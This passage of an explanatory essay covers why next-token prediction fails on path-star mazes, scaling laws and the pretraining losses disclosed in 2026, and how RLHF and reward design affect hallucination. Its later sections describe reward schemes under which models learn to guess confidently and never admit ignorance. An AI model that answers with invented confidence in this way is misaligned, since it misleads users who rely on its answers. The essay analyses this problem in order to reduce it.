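The only real choice is whether to go from 7 to 3 or to 25. Working backward makes it easy, because the only link into 61 is from 8, and the only link into 8 is from 25.

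During ordinary training, the model is given the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, which is called teacher forcing. Given "7, 25", it can find the 8 by looking for the link that starts with 25, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer.

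The shortcut is easy to learn, and it works for every point on the route except the first one after the start. Once the model has learned it, only the token for that first point can still push the model towards the real solution, and predicting that token takes the whole chain of backward steps. A chain with one wrong step does no better than a guess, so getting close doesn't lower the loss. If each of five steps could be any of ten operations, there would be 100,000 possible chains, and only one would work. The difficulty is finding that chain, even though doing so would remove a loss of ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, each time the model has to guess the first step among five paths.

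The researchers trained several models on 200,000 mazes each, until the models fit those mazes perfectly. Some were small transformers (the standard design for language models) trained from scratch, one was a pretrained GPT-2, and one was Mamba, which has a different design. On new mazes of the same shape, the models did no better than choosing a path at random, getting about 50% right with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers gave them a random first step, the models in nearly every setting followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, so they had learned the shortcut.

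Two changes to the training helped. In one, the models wrote the route backward from the goal, and even models trained from scratch learned to solve the maze. In the other, called teacherless training, the researchers replaced the visible part of the answer with meaningless tokens, which removed the shortcut. This worked on some of the easier mazes, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training examples.

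The success with backward routes narrows what the experiment shows, because those models still predicted one token at a time with the correct answer in view, and only the order had changed. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but didn't test, that the same failure affects story-writing, where an author has to plan a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it.

### What later work changed

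*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the maze as a proposed counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction can learn any task. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that ordinary next-token training can learn the task if the examples change slightly. It was enough to hide or scramble some of the visible answer, add side branches to the paths, mix mazes of different sizes, or sometimes ask for a route to a point partway along a path. Frydenlund's explanation is that each change gives the model easier versions of the same problem, such as working back two steps, which bring it closer to working back four.

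This suggests that the original task is unusually hard. People write about easy problems as well as hard ones, so ordinary text may supply the easier versions that the maze lacks. But Frydenlund's methods all stopped working as the mazes grew, and the largest had only five paths. The results show that the failure can be avoided in small mazes, but not whether next-token training can learn long searches.

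In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once instead of only the next one. After training, the models still wrote one token at a time. On mazes with two paths of five points, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%.

They worked out why in a smaller maze with a single point between the start and the goal. The extra token in this maze is the goal itself, so the model's first layer learns to look at the goal. The second layer can then find the point that leads to it. Ordinary training doesn't give the first layer this separate training signal. The benefit varied a lot on other puzzles. When the models had to predict seven tokens at once, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% on a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, but only from 60% to 65% on Countdown, where the aim is to reach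 a target number by arithmetic.

Training models to predict several tokens doesn't fully solve the problem. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that models trained to predict four tokens at once failed on a set of mazes with five paths, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved all of them. In tests on stories in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), several methods of this kind also made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token.

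The most surprising result comes from *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), which kept next-token training but had the model memorise the links of one huge maze during training, instead of reading a new maze in each prompt. The model then found routes it had never seen, in mazes of up to 50,000 points, with accuracy as high as 100%. It could do this even when its only route-finding practice was on the first step, which had been impossible to learn before.

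The researchers found that the model had given similar internal representations to points on the same path, so it could choose the first step just by picking the neighbour most similar to the goal. Nothing in the training required this arrangement, and they can't fully explain why it arises. If the same thing happens with ordinary facts, models may be able to plan better with what they learned in pretraining than with what they have just read. So far the evidence comes only from artificial mazes, and for the large ones it was important to show the model every link in both directions.

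*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) also gives theoretical support for next-token training over longer stretches of text. The maze therefore shows that a particular way of training can fail to teach some abilities that perfect prediction would require. All the remedies changed the examples, their order or the prediction target, and none used human feedback.

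### Abilities a model has but does not show

Millidge's example of the alignment question assumes that the model has the knowledge to answer. It doesn't give the answer because a typical author wouldn't. Similarly, a chess model trained only on games between people will predict the moves people make, including the bad ones. One commenter on Yudkowsky's argument proposed training on game records that give the result before the moves. The user could then ask for a game that White wins, and the model should predict stronger play for White. Another commenter answered that this would still be pattern-matching on human games, while a program such as Stockfish optimizes directly for winning.

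A low score doesn't prove that an ability is missing, since the model may be continuing the text as a weak student would. nost adds that a model may be able to solve every problem on a test but fail because of small differences in wording.

OpenAI reported that GPT-3 translated French better when its prompt included more worked examples. The pseudonymous researcher janus, whose experiments nost describes, found that without examples GPT-3 often failed to translate at all, and instead produced a blank line or repeated the French. GPT-3 could already translate, and the examples mostly made it clear that the task was translation.

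To find out what a model can do, nost recommended training it briefly on the task, which gives it a reason to use the ability, as food at the end of a maze does for a mouse. Such training could create the ability instead of revealing it, but nost doubted that this happens much, because adjusting only the bias terms, a small set of the model's parameters, works about as well as adjusting all of them. nost later learned of P-tuning, a 2021 method that uses training to find a good prompt instead of relying on a person to write one. With P-tuning, GPT models did about as well as BERT models of similar size on a standard set of language tests, though they had scored much lower with hand-written prompts.

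## Whether pretraining is still producing gains

Even if text prediction could in principle keep improving models without limit, the gains could stop in practice. Developers could run out of text, or further improvement could cost more than anyone will spend. Until late 2026 outsiders had to guess how close either limit was, because the leading companies kept their models' prediction losses secret. OpenAI published its losses on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic did the same twelve days later.

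### What more parameters and more text should buy

A model's loss falls in a regular way as the model and its training text grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

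N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents a and b set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. In the 2022 fit, E was 1.6934, A was 406.4, a was 0.3392, B was 410.7 and b was 0.2849.

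Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Most developers at the time had chosen a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by building Chinchilla. It took about as much computing to train as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, and the formula also gives it the lower loss.

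| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Chinchilla, ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.039 | 0.074 | 1.806 |
| Chinchilla, a hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.018 | 0.038 | 1.750 |

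Making Chinchilla ten times larger and training it on ten times more text would take a hundred times the computing and lower the loss by 0.115. Doing it again would take another hundredfold increase in computing and lower the loss by only about half as much. Each step removes about half of the loss that remains above the floor, so the gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. If the supply of text had ended at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have lowered the loss by only 0.085.

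These constants are uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data from 240 of the original training runs by reading the colours of the points in a published graph, then fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of Chinchilla's lead authors later confirmed. With the new constants, the first tenfold step lowers the loss by 0.088 instead of 0.115, and the floor is 1.82 instead of 1.69. The two floors differ by more than the gain from that step, so even people working from the same experiments can disagree about how much improvement is left.

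The advice on how much training data to use has held up better. The corrected fit recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) got the same ratio with three ways of counting parameters, whose totals differed by up to 15%. However, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula's predictions get worse the further the target model's compute exceeds that of the models used for the fit.

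The formula also assumes that the developer changes only the model's size and the amount of text. Better text or a better design changes the formula's constants, which can lower the loss without extra computing. Steady progress is therefore possible despite diminishing returns to scale, as long as developers keep improving the text or design.

### Why pretraining seemed to have stalled

The last row of the table requires 140 trillion tokens, and that much good text may not exist. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the supply. Its figures, since updated with data for 2024, put Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most open training sets, at about 130 trillion tokens. The estimate for all the pages that search engines index is 510 trillion, with a plausible range of 130 to 2,100 trillion, and the estimate for the whole web is 3,100 trillion.

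Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use only 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. Developers can also train on good text more than once, which they treat as multiplying the supply by up to five. With both adjustments, the effective supply is about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years, so the forecast centres on 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

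The best-known statement of this worry came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company. He told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data", because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet.

Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. Many reviewers found the improvement small for a model that cost many times more to use than its predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 did much worse at mathematics than smaller models that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. To many observers, pretraining seemed to have stopped producing gains, and attention moved to RLVR.

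Raschka objected throughout that pretraining had become boring but had not levelled off. Outsiders could not tell who was right, because a disappointing product might mean either that the loss had stopped falling or that it had fallen by the expected amount and people had hoped for more.

### What OpenAI's losses show

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. Pachocki argues that most other methods in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Pachocki also proposes that companies use loss to agree on shared limits, which is why OpenAI was willing to give competitors a clearer view of its position.

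OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training, as it had already done for GPT-4.5. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine learning, OpenAI prefers private material because models may have seen the questions in public benchmarks, or close variants, during training. A better score on those benchmarks can therefore come from memory.

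The table's figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 2026 model come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The figures for the other models come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The last column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave the right token.

| Model | Year | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the right token |
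|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| A model that produced new mathematics | 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |

The losses are far lower than those in the Chinchilla table because code is more predictable than prose. Small differences in loss matter more than they seem to, because they add up over a text. On average, GPT-4.5 would give a 100-token piece of code a probability 16 times as high as GPT-4o would. For the 2026 model, the factor is about 1.8 million.

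GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its predecessors, but progress had slowed. Its loss was 0.034 below GPT-4's after two years of work, whereas GPT-4's was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training. Loss doesn't reflect that progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that o3 had about the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 149 on a capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o.

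The pessimists were largely right about OpenAI from 2023 to 2025, but wrong about what would follow. Mowshowitz says the recovery began with GPT-5.3 and calls the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap.

There may have been more progress in the slow years than the record shows, because it gives each model's loss and date but not its cost. GPT-4o was much cheaper to run than GPT-4, and getting the same loss from a cheaper model is also progress. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the compute used in training, which would separate gains due to better methods from those due to more compute.

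### Three readings of the break in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures for the 13 models it had reported since GPT-3.5, leaving out a newer internal model. The best fit put the bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. Cotra et al. call the acceleration very striking and discuss which further data would help to explain it.

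The loss fell by roughly 0.12 over the steep part of the line, which covers only about nine months. Quoting this drop as a yearly rate makes the trend sound more settled than it is.

The figures could mean that pretraining research has become permanently faster. Mowshowitz takes them as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. Pachocki thinks another "avalanche" of basic advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that AI is expected to contribute to them.

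The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a less dramatic explanation and criticises METR for omitting it. gw says it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's line bends at almost exactly that time. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, and gw infers five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough to fix the problem, apply the accumulated improvements and then scale up. gw argues that this should be the default explanation until someone finds evidence against it, but doesn't claim that it is certain.

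If gw is right, the measured rates understate progress in the slow years and overstate it in the fast months, so an average over the whole period is a better guide. The figure fell from GPT-3.5's 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year. That is nearly three times the rate measured in the slow years, but well under half the rate measured in the fast months.

If the loss fell faster because of a backlog, it should soon slow again as the backlog runs out, whereas a lasting acceleration should continue. OpenAI's unreleased November model has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the loss was still falling at the time of the post. But this is only one model, and it could be part of the same backlog.

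Anthropic's losses are a partial check, because a problem inside OpenAI can't explain another company's results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published them on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Both companies' loss curves slope downward. Only the slopes are comparable, as oaoage notes, because each company measures loss on its own code.

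The last three points on Anthropic's curve are unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, loss fell steeply with the November model, which also scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on capability. This makes it less likely that the fast progress of 2026 was only OpenAI catching up. But Anthropic's curve has also had slow stretches. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss.

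### Whether the fall is real

The third reading is that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how it was measured. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, raised this concern. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it is possible. It could happen in three ways.

The loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If a piece of code takes 1,000 tokens and a model's total penalty on it is 910 nats, the loss is 0.91. With a new tokenizer that splits the same code into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model would still have a total penalty of 910 nats, but its loss would rise to 0.96.

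OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer, which probably made later models look slightly worse than they were. The tokenizer change could therefore account for some of the apparent stall.

The fall in loss in 2026 is much harder to explain by a change in tokenizer. To lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 on its own, the change would have to split the same code into 18% more tokens, which would make every model slower and more expensive to run.

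OpenAI also acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out code, which makes each loss less precise. But every model predicts the same code, so an unusually hard sample would raise the loss for all of them, and most of the error cancels when one compares models. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a fall of 0.14. The comparison would still be biased if something made this code easier for newer models in particular. For instance, if OpenAI's earlier models wrote some of it, later models trained on similar output might predict it more easily.

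The small number of models limits METR's fit more than the small amount of code does. A line with one bend has four parameters (two slopes, a height and the date of the bend), and 13 points are too few to estimate them precisely. The direction of the change is clear, but its date and the factor of seven are less certain.

The objection about code is the most serious of these. Developers have been training on more code because customers want models that can program, and this makes a model better at predicting code even if it improves at nothing else. Raschka thinks some future gains may depend on unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. Kaplan makes the more general point that a company can change its model's loss by altering the training mix or the test format.

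This may well explain part of the fall, but there is some indirect evidence against it being the main cause. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied how the capability of open models relates to the loss of their base models, and got similar results whether loss was measured on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining text. Code was therefore not a misleading choice for those models. Ivanov is unsure whether the findings carry over to closed models such as OpenAI's.

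OpenAI could resolve most of these doubts by publishing the loss per character on several kinds of text, including prose written after the models were trained. On current evidence, prediction probably improved substantially in 2026, though by somewhat less than a test on code indicates.

### Better text and better models

Some of the improvement comes from spending more on computing, but probably less than most people assume. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were each trained with under 10²⁶ operations, and often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. A company that lowers its loss with that much computing must be getting more out of each operation.

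Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, looked for the source of such efficiency. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published model recipe and a public collection of training text that represented the state of the art. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model, and cover changes in design and training technique. The collections start with OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, and end with Ultra-FineWeb, which comes from a scrape of the whole web. Ultra-FineWeb's makers trained a separate model to select the text most likely to improve performance.

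Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipe and text from different years, such as a 2019 recipe on 2025 text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and repeated runs to reduce noise. They could not compare the models by loss, because a model tends to do best on the kind of text it was trained on.

A model trained on the 2025 text needed a twelfth of the computing to reach the same score as one trained on the 2019 text. The 2025 recipe reduced the computing by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two factors gives a reduction of about 44-fold over six years, or nearly twofold a year.

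The experiment's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of McCandlish's figure. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of about 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 collection had more text than that, at 9 billion tokens. The twelvefold gain therefore shows the effect of better text when there is plenty of it, but not what happens when the good text runs out.

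Patel and Han expect the balance to be different for large models. A small model has little capacity, so junk in its training text harms it a lot. A large model can be trained on nearly everything without much harm. Filtering too strictly would leave so little text that the developer would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger collection of lower quality. They also think that measuring better models by efficiency understates their value. Much research on model design has gone into preventing failures that appear only at scale, such as training that becomes unstable or runs out of memory, and without that work developers could not have used more computing.

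Whether the supply of text runs short depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 to one, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens, a small part of the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using up the supply at that ratio would take about 500 times more computing. But companies now train much smaller models on much more text, because small models are cheaper to run, and running them is a large part of the cost of reinforcement learning. Patel and Han estimate that companies use up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. At that upper figure, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would have about 90 billion parameters and use about 180 trillion tokens, more than Common Crawl is estimated to contain.

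The forecast of a shortage of training text around 2028 is therefore still reasonable, even though the slowdown that seemed to confirm it has ended. Developers will be able to work around a shortage by repeating text, shifting some compute back to larger models, or training on images and video, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate to be equivalent to roughly 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens. Each option has drawbacks, and none improves models as easily as collecting more web pages once did.

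### Text written by models

Developers can also have models write new training text. Patel and Han say laboratories already do this widely, but they did not test whether such synthetic text can enlarge a collection without making the model worse. They have no particular reason to think it can't. If it can't, they expect gains from pretraining to slow, because there is no second internet to train on and filtering the existing one can help only so much.

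A model can't teach another model new facts when those facts are arbitrary, such as birthdays, because the next model would only learn the invented dates.

Synthetic text can help in other ways. A text that states a fact in several ways gives the next model practice at recalling it from unfamiliar cues. A model can also write down what follows from known facts, so that the next model can learn the conclusions directly. For some tasks, software can check the results, which lets developers select training text that is better than what the model usually writes. If a model solves a mathematics problem in only two of a hundred attempts, for example, the developer can keep just those two solutions.

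Adding model-generated text to the pretraining data makes it hard to say what counts as pretraining alone. Suppose a company trains a model with RLVR until it solves difficult problems, then adds its correct solutions to the text for the next base model. The next model learns only by predicting tokens, and its loss on mathematics will probably fall. But the solutions exist because a program rewarded the earlier model for right answers, so the improvement depends on reinforcement learning as well as prediction.

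This is still pretraining if we define pretraining by its method, since the model is predicting the next token over a large body of text. That definition is reasonable for asking whether companies should keep investing in pretraining. The argument about human feedback needs a stricter one, because its third premise is that further gains need a signal about what is good. If the training text includes solutions that passed a check, it already contains that signal. The success of a model trained on such text would therefore support the premise, although the signal comes from a program and not from people.

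The same applies, more weakly, to ordinary web text. Since 2023 people have posted a lot of text from ChatGPT and similar systems, and they tend to post the answers they found useful. A base model trained on a recent copy of the web therefore learns to predict text that human feedback has shaped twice, once when the company trained the system and again when someone chose what to post.

Models that reason at length became available in late 2024, early enough for their output to enter the training text of later models. Some of the fall in OpenAI's 2026 loss could come from that output, but the published losses can't show how much. A laboratory could test this by training two base models of the same size with the same amount of compute, one only on text that people wrote before 2023 and the other on newer text that includes the output of reasoning models. It could then compare their losses on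 new human writing and on mathematics. If the model trained on the newer text did better only on mathematics, reinforcement learning would account for a good part of what now looks like progress in prediction.

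## What human feedback adds that text prediction does not

The argument's third premise is that further gains need a signal about what is good, and that human feedback is that signal. The need for such a signal is easy to accept, because likely text is not always good text. Whether human feedback is that signal is harder to judge, because it depends on what RLHF does to a model and whether other methods can do the same.

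### Turning comparisons into a score

People usually compare answers from a model that has already learned to imitate good ones. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

The reward model is often a copy of the same model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number (the reward) instead of probabilities for the next token. Developers train it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that works like chess ratings and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

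P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The loss on each pair is −ln P, where P is the predicted chance of the answer that the person actually preferred. The loss is 0.13 if that answer's reward is 2 higher, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if its reward is 2 lower. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, so the reward model is also a predictor, but it predicts which answers people choose rather than what they write.

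People's choices between answers are only partly predictable. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had not been trained on about 70% of the time. The rewards are also meaningful only relative to one another, since adding 10 to every answer's reward would leave every prediction unchanged.

### How training reweights the answers

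In the last step, the model writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. The training software then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. It tries to maximise

average reward − β × average of ln(new probability / old probability)

Both averages are over the answers the model now writes, and the old probabilities come from the model as it was before this step. The second term penalises the model for departing from that earlier version, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model near the kinds of answer that the reward model can score accurately, which limits over-optimisation. It also stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

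The best possible result has a simple form. Suppose the software moves a sliver of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so the quantity

reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability)

must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving probability to the first would pay. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

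where Z is the sum of old probability × e^(reward/β) over all possible answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

As an example, take a factual question to which the model gives one of three answers, and set β to 1.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × e^reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and wrong | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.29 |
| Right | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.60 |
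| Admits ignorance | 0.10 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.11 |

The right answer's share triples, but the model still gives other answers. A model that always gave the right answer would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, for a net of 0.39. The mixture in the table gets an average reward of 1.32 and a penalty of 0.42, for a net of 0.90. The share of answers that admit ignorance barely grows, even though people prefer them to the wrong answer, because the right answer's share grows so much more.

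When β is 1, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by the odds that a person would prefer the first. People prefer the right answer to the wrong one by about 7.4 to 1, so training raises the right answer's odds against the wrong one from 0.29 to 2.1.

If we add a fourth answer, an excellent explanation that the model would write once in a million tries, and give it a reward of 5, training multiplies its weight by 148. The trained model would still write it only about once in 16,500 tries. To come up half the time, it would need a reward of about 14.7, meaning people would choose the wrong answer over it only once in more than two million comparisons. With a weaker penalty, at β = 0.25, the excellent answer would come up about 45% of the time, but weakening the penalty also magnifies any mistakes in the reward model.

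The formula describes the ideal result, but real training learns only from answers that the model writes. A one-in-a-million answer has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 tries. RLHF is therefore good at making a fairly common answer the usual one, but bad at finding a rare one in a single step. Researchers disagree about whether many steps in a row can build new abilities.

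### What the reward measures

Pretraining compares the model's prediction with the text one token at a time. Suppose a 200-token answer about a medicine is correct except that the warning lacks the word "not". Almost every token is likely, but the answer is dangerous, and a careful reader would reject all of it. *Lecture 1*, from a course on RLHF, describes a similar difference within post-training, where imitation often teaches a model to repeat particular sequences of tokens, while preference training changes answers as a whole.

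Imitation also shows the model only good answers, never its own mistakes. Goldberg uses an argument from learning theory to explain why this matters. A learner who only watches depends on the teacher's choice of examples. If the answer in every example is "yes", the learner may conclude that the answer is always yes. A learner who can try out answers will eventually say yes when the answer is no, and be corrected. A teacher could mislead this learner only by giving false feedback.

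Goldberg thinks this is part of the case for reinforcement learning, but rests the main case on honesty.

### Whether imitation teaches a model to invent

Goldberg credits this argument to John Schulman, who made it in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman used two questions about Star Wars as examples. Training a model that knows the films to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked their genre teaches it to answer from what it knows. But if a model has never come across the spin-off film about Han Solo, training it to answer "Solo" when asked for the film's name teaches it to supply a plausible name.

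Schulman expected the same problem in small models that developers train on ChatGPT's answers, because those answers can contain facts the small models haven't learned. Goldberg adds that, conversely, if ChatGPT answers "I don't know" to a question the small model could answer, the small model learns to withhold the answer. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summarising a supplied document, where everything needed is in the prompt, or to writing a story.

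Later experiments confirmed that fine-tuning can increase hallucination. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and that their tendency to hallucinate rises in proportion to how many they learn. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites related work in which models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones.

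The explanation is less certain. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't, then tested it on other facts it could recall before training. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% as the model adapted to the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training included only facts it could already recall, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

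This fits Schulman's account, but it would also happen if new facts disturbed old ones stored in a similar way. To separate the two explanations, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If training on unknown facts teaches a habit of making things up, both kinds should do similar damage. But a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4. Names that were part realistic and part code lowered it by an amount in between.

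The experiment shows that interference between similar facts causes much of the forgetting. It is weaker evidence against Schulman, because it counts an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get that question right. Schulman was worried about questions the model could never answer. If a model used to answer "I don't know" when asked where an obscure village was, and now names a country at random, the result would not change. A habit learned from codes also might not carry over to questions about ordinary places.

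Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the forgetting without reinforcement learning. They first trained the model on familiar facts, then trained it on new ones with a penalty for departing from its predictions after the first stage, much like the penalty in RLHF. This cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Forgetting is therefore not a good reason to prefer RLHF, so the honesty argument has to rest on the questions that a model can't answer.

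### Rewarding "I don't know"

Schulman thought that models can often tell whether they know the answer to a simple question. On this view, imitation can teach a model to say "I don't know", but teaching it when to say so takes reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this. It took open models that had already been through post-training, trained them further on one set of factual questions, and tested them on four sets. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B when it had no documents to consult.

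| Further training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Imitating correct answers | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Imitating "I don't know" on questions it can't answer | 20% | 34% | 47% |
| RLHF | 21% | 58% | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning: +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning: +1 if right, 0 for "I don't know", −1 if wrong | 31% | 21% | 49% |

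Training on correct answers stopped the model from ever admitting ignorance, as Schulman and Goldberg predicted. The share of right answers also fell, so some of the damage may have another cause. The same kind of training cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 83% to 16%, perhaps because the model had learned to answer without working through the problems.

The fifth row shows that reinforcement learning doesn't fix the problem by itself. The method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. If an invented answer and "I don't know" both score −1, training doesn't favor the honest answer, and an occasional lucky guess reinforces guessing. When "I don't know" scored 0 instead, wrong answers fell by more than half compared with the untrained model.

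Goldberg's objection to imitation is that developers don't know what a model knows. Wei and colleagues partly addressed this by asking the model each training question 256 times. If it was never right, they changed the answer it would be trained to imitate to "I don't know". This training made the model more cautious, but it lost more than a third of its right answers. It also became too cautious on grade-school mathematics, where it answered "I don't know" 91% of the time. The model trained with three reward levels did so only 3% of the time and got 85% right.

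It still matters how large the rewards are. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it should answer only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which uses this reward, suggests setting λ to 1 for homework help, which gives a threshold of 50%, and to 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives 99%. RLVR ordinarily works as if λ were zero, so guessing is always worthwhile.

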